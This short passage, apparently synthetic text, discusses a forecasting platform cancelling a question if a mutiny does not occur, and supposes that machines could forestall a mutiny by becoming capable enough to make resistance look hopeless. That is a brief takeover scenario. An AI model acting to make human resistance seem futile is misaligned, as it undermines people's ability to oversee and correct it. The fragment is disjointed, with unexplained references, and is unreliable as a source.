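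The platform would cancel the second question if no such mutiny took place. But machines could prevent a mutiny by becoming good enough to make it look hopeless, so the warning would have to come from the question about the fleet.
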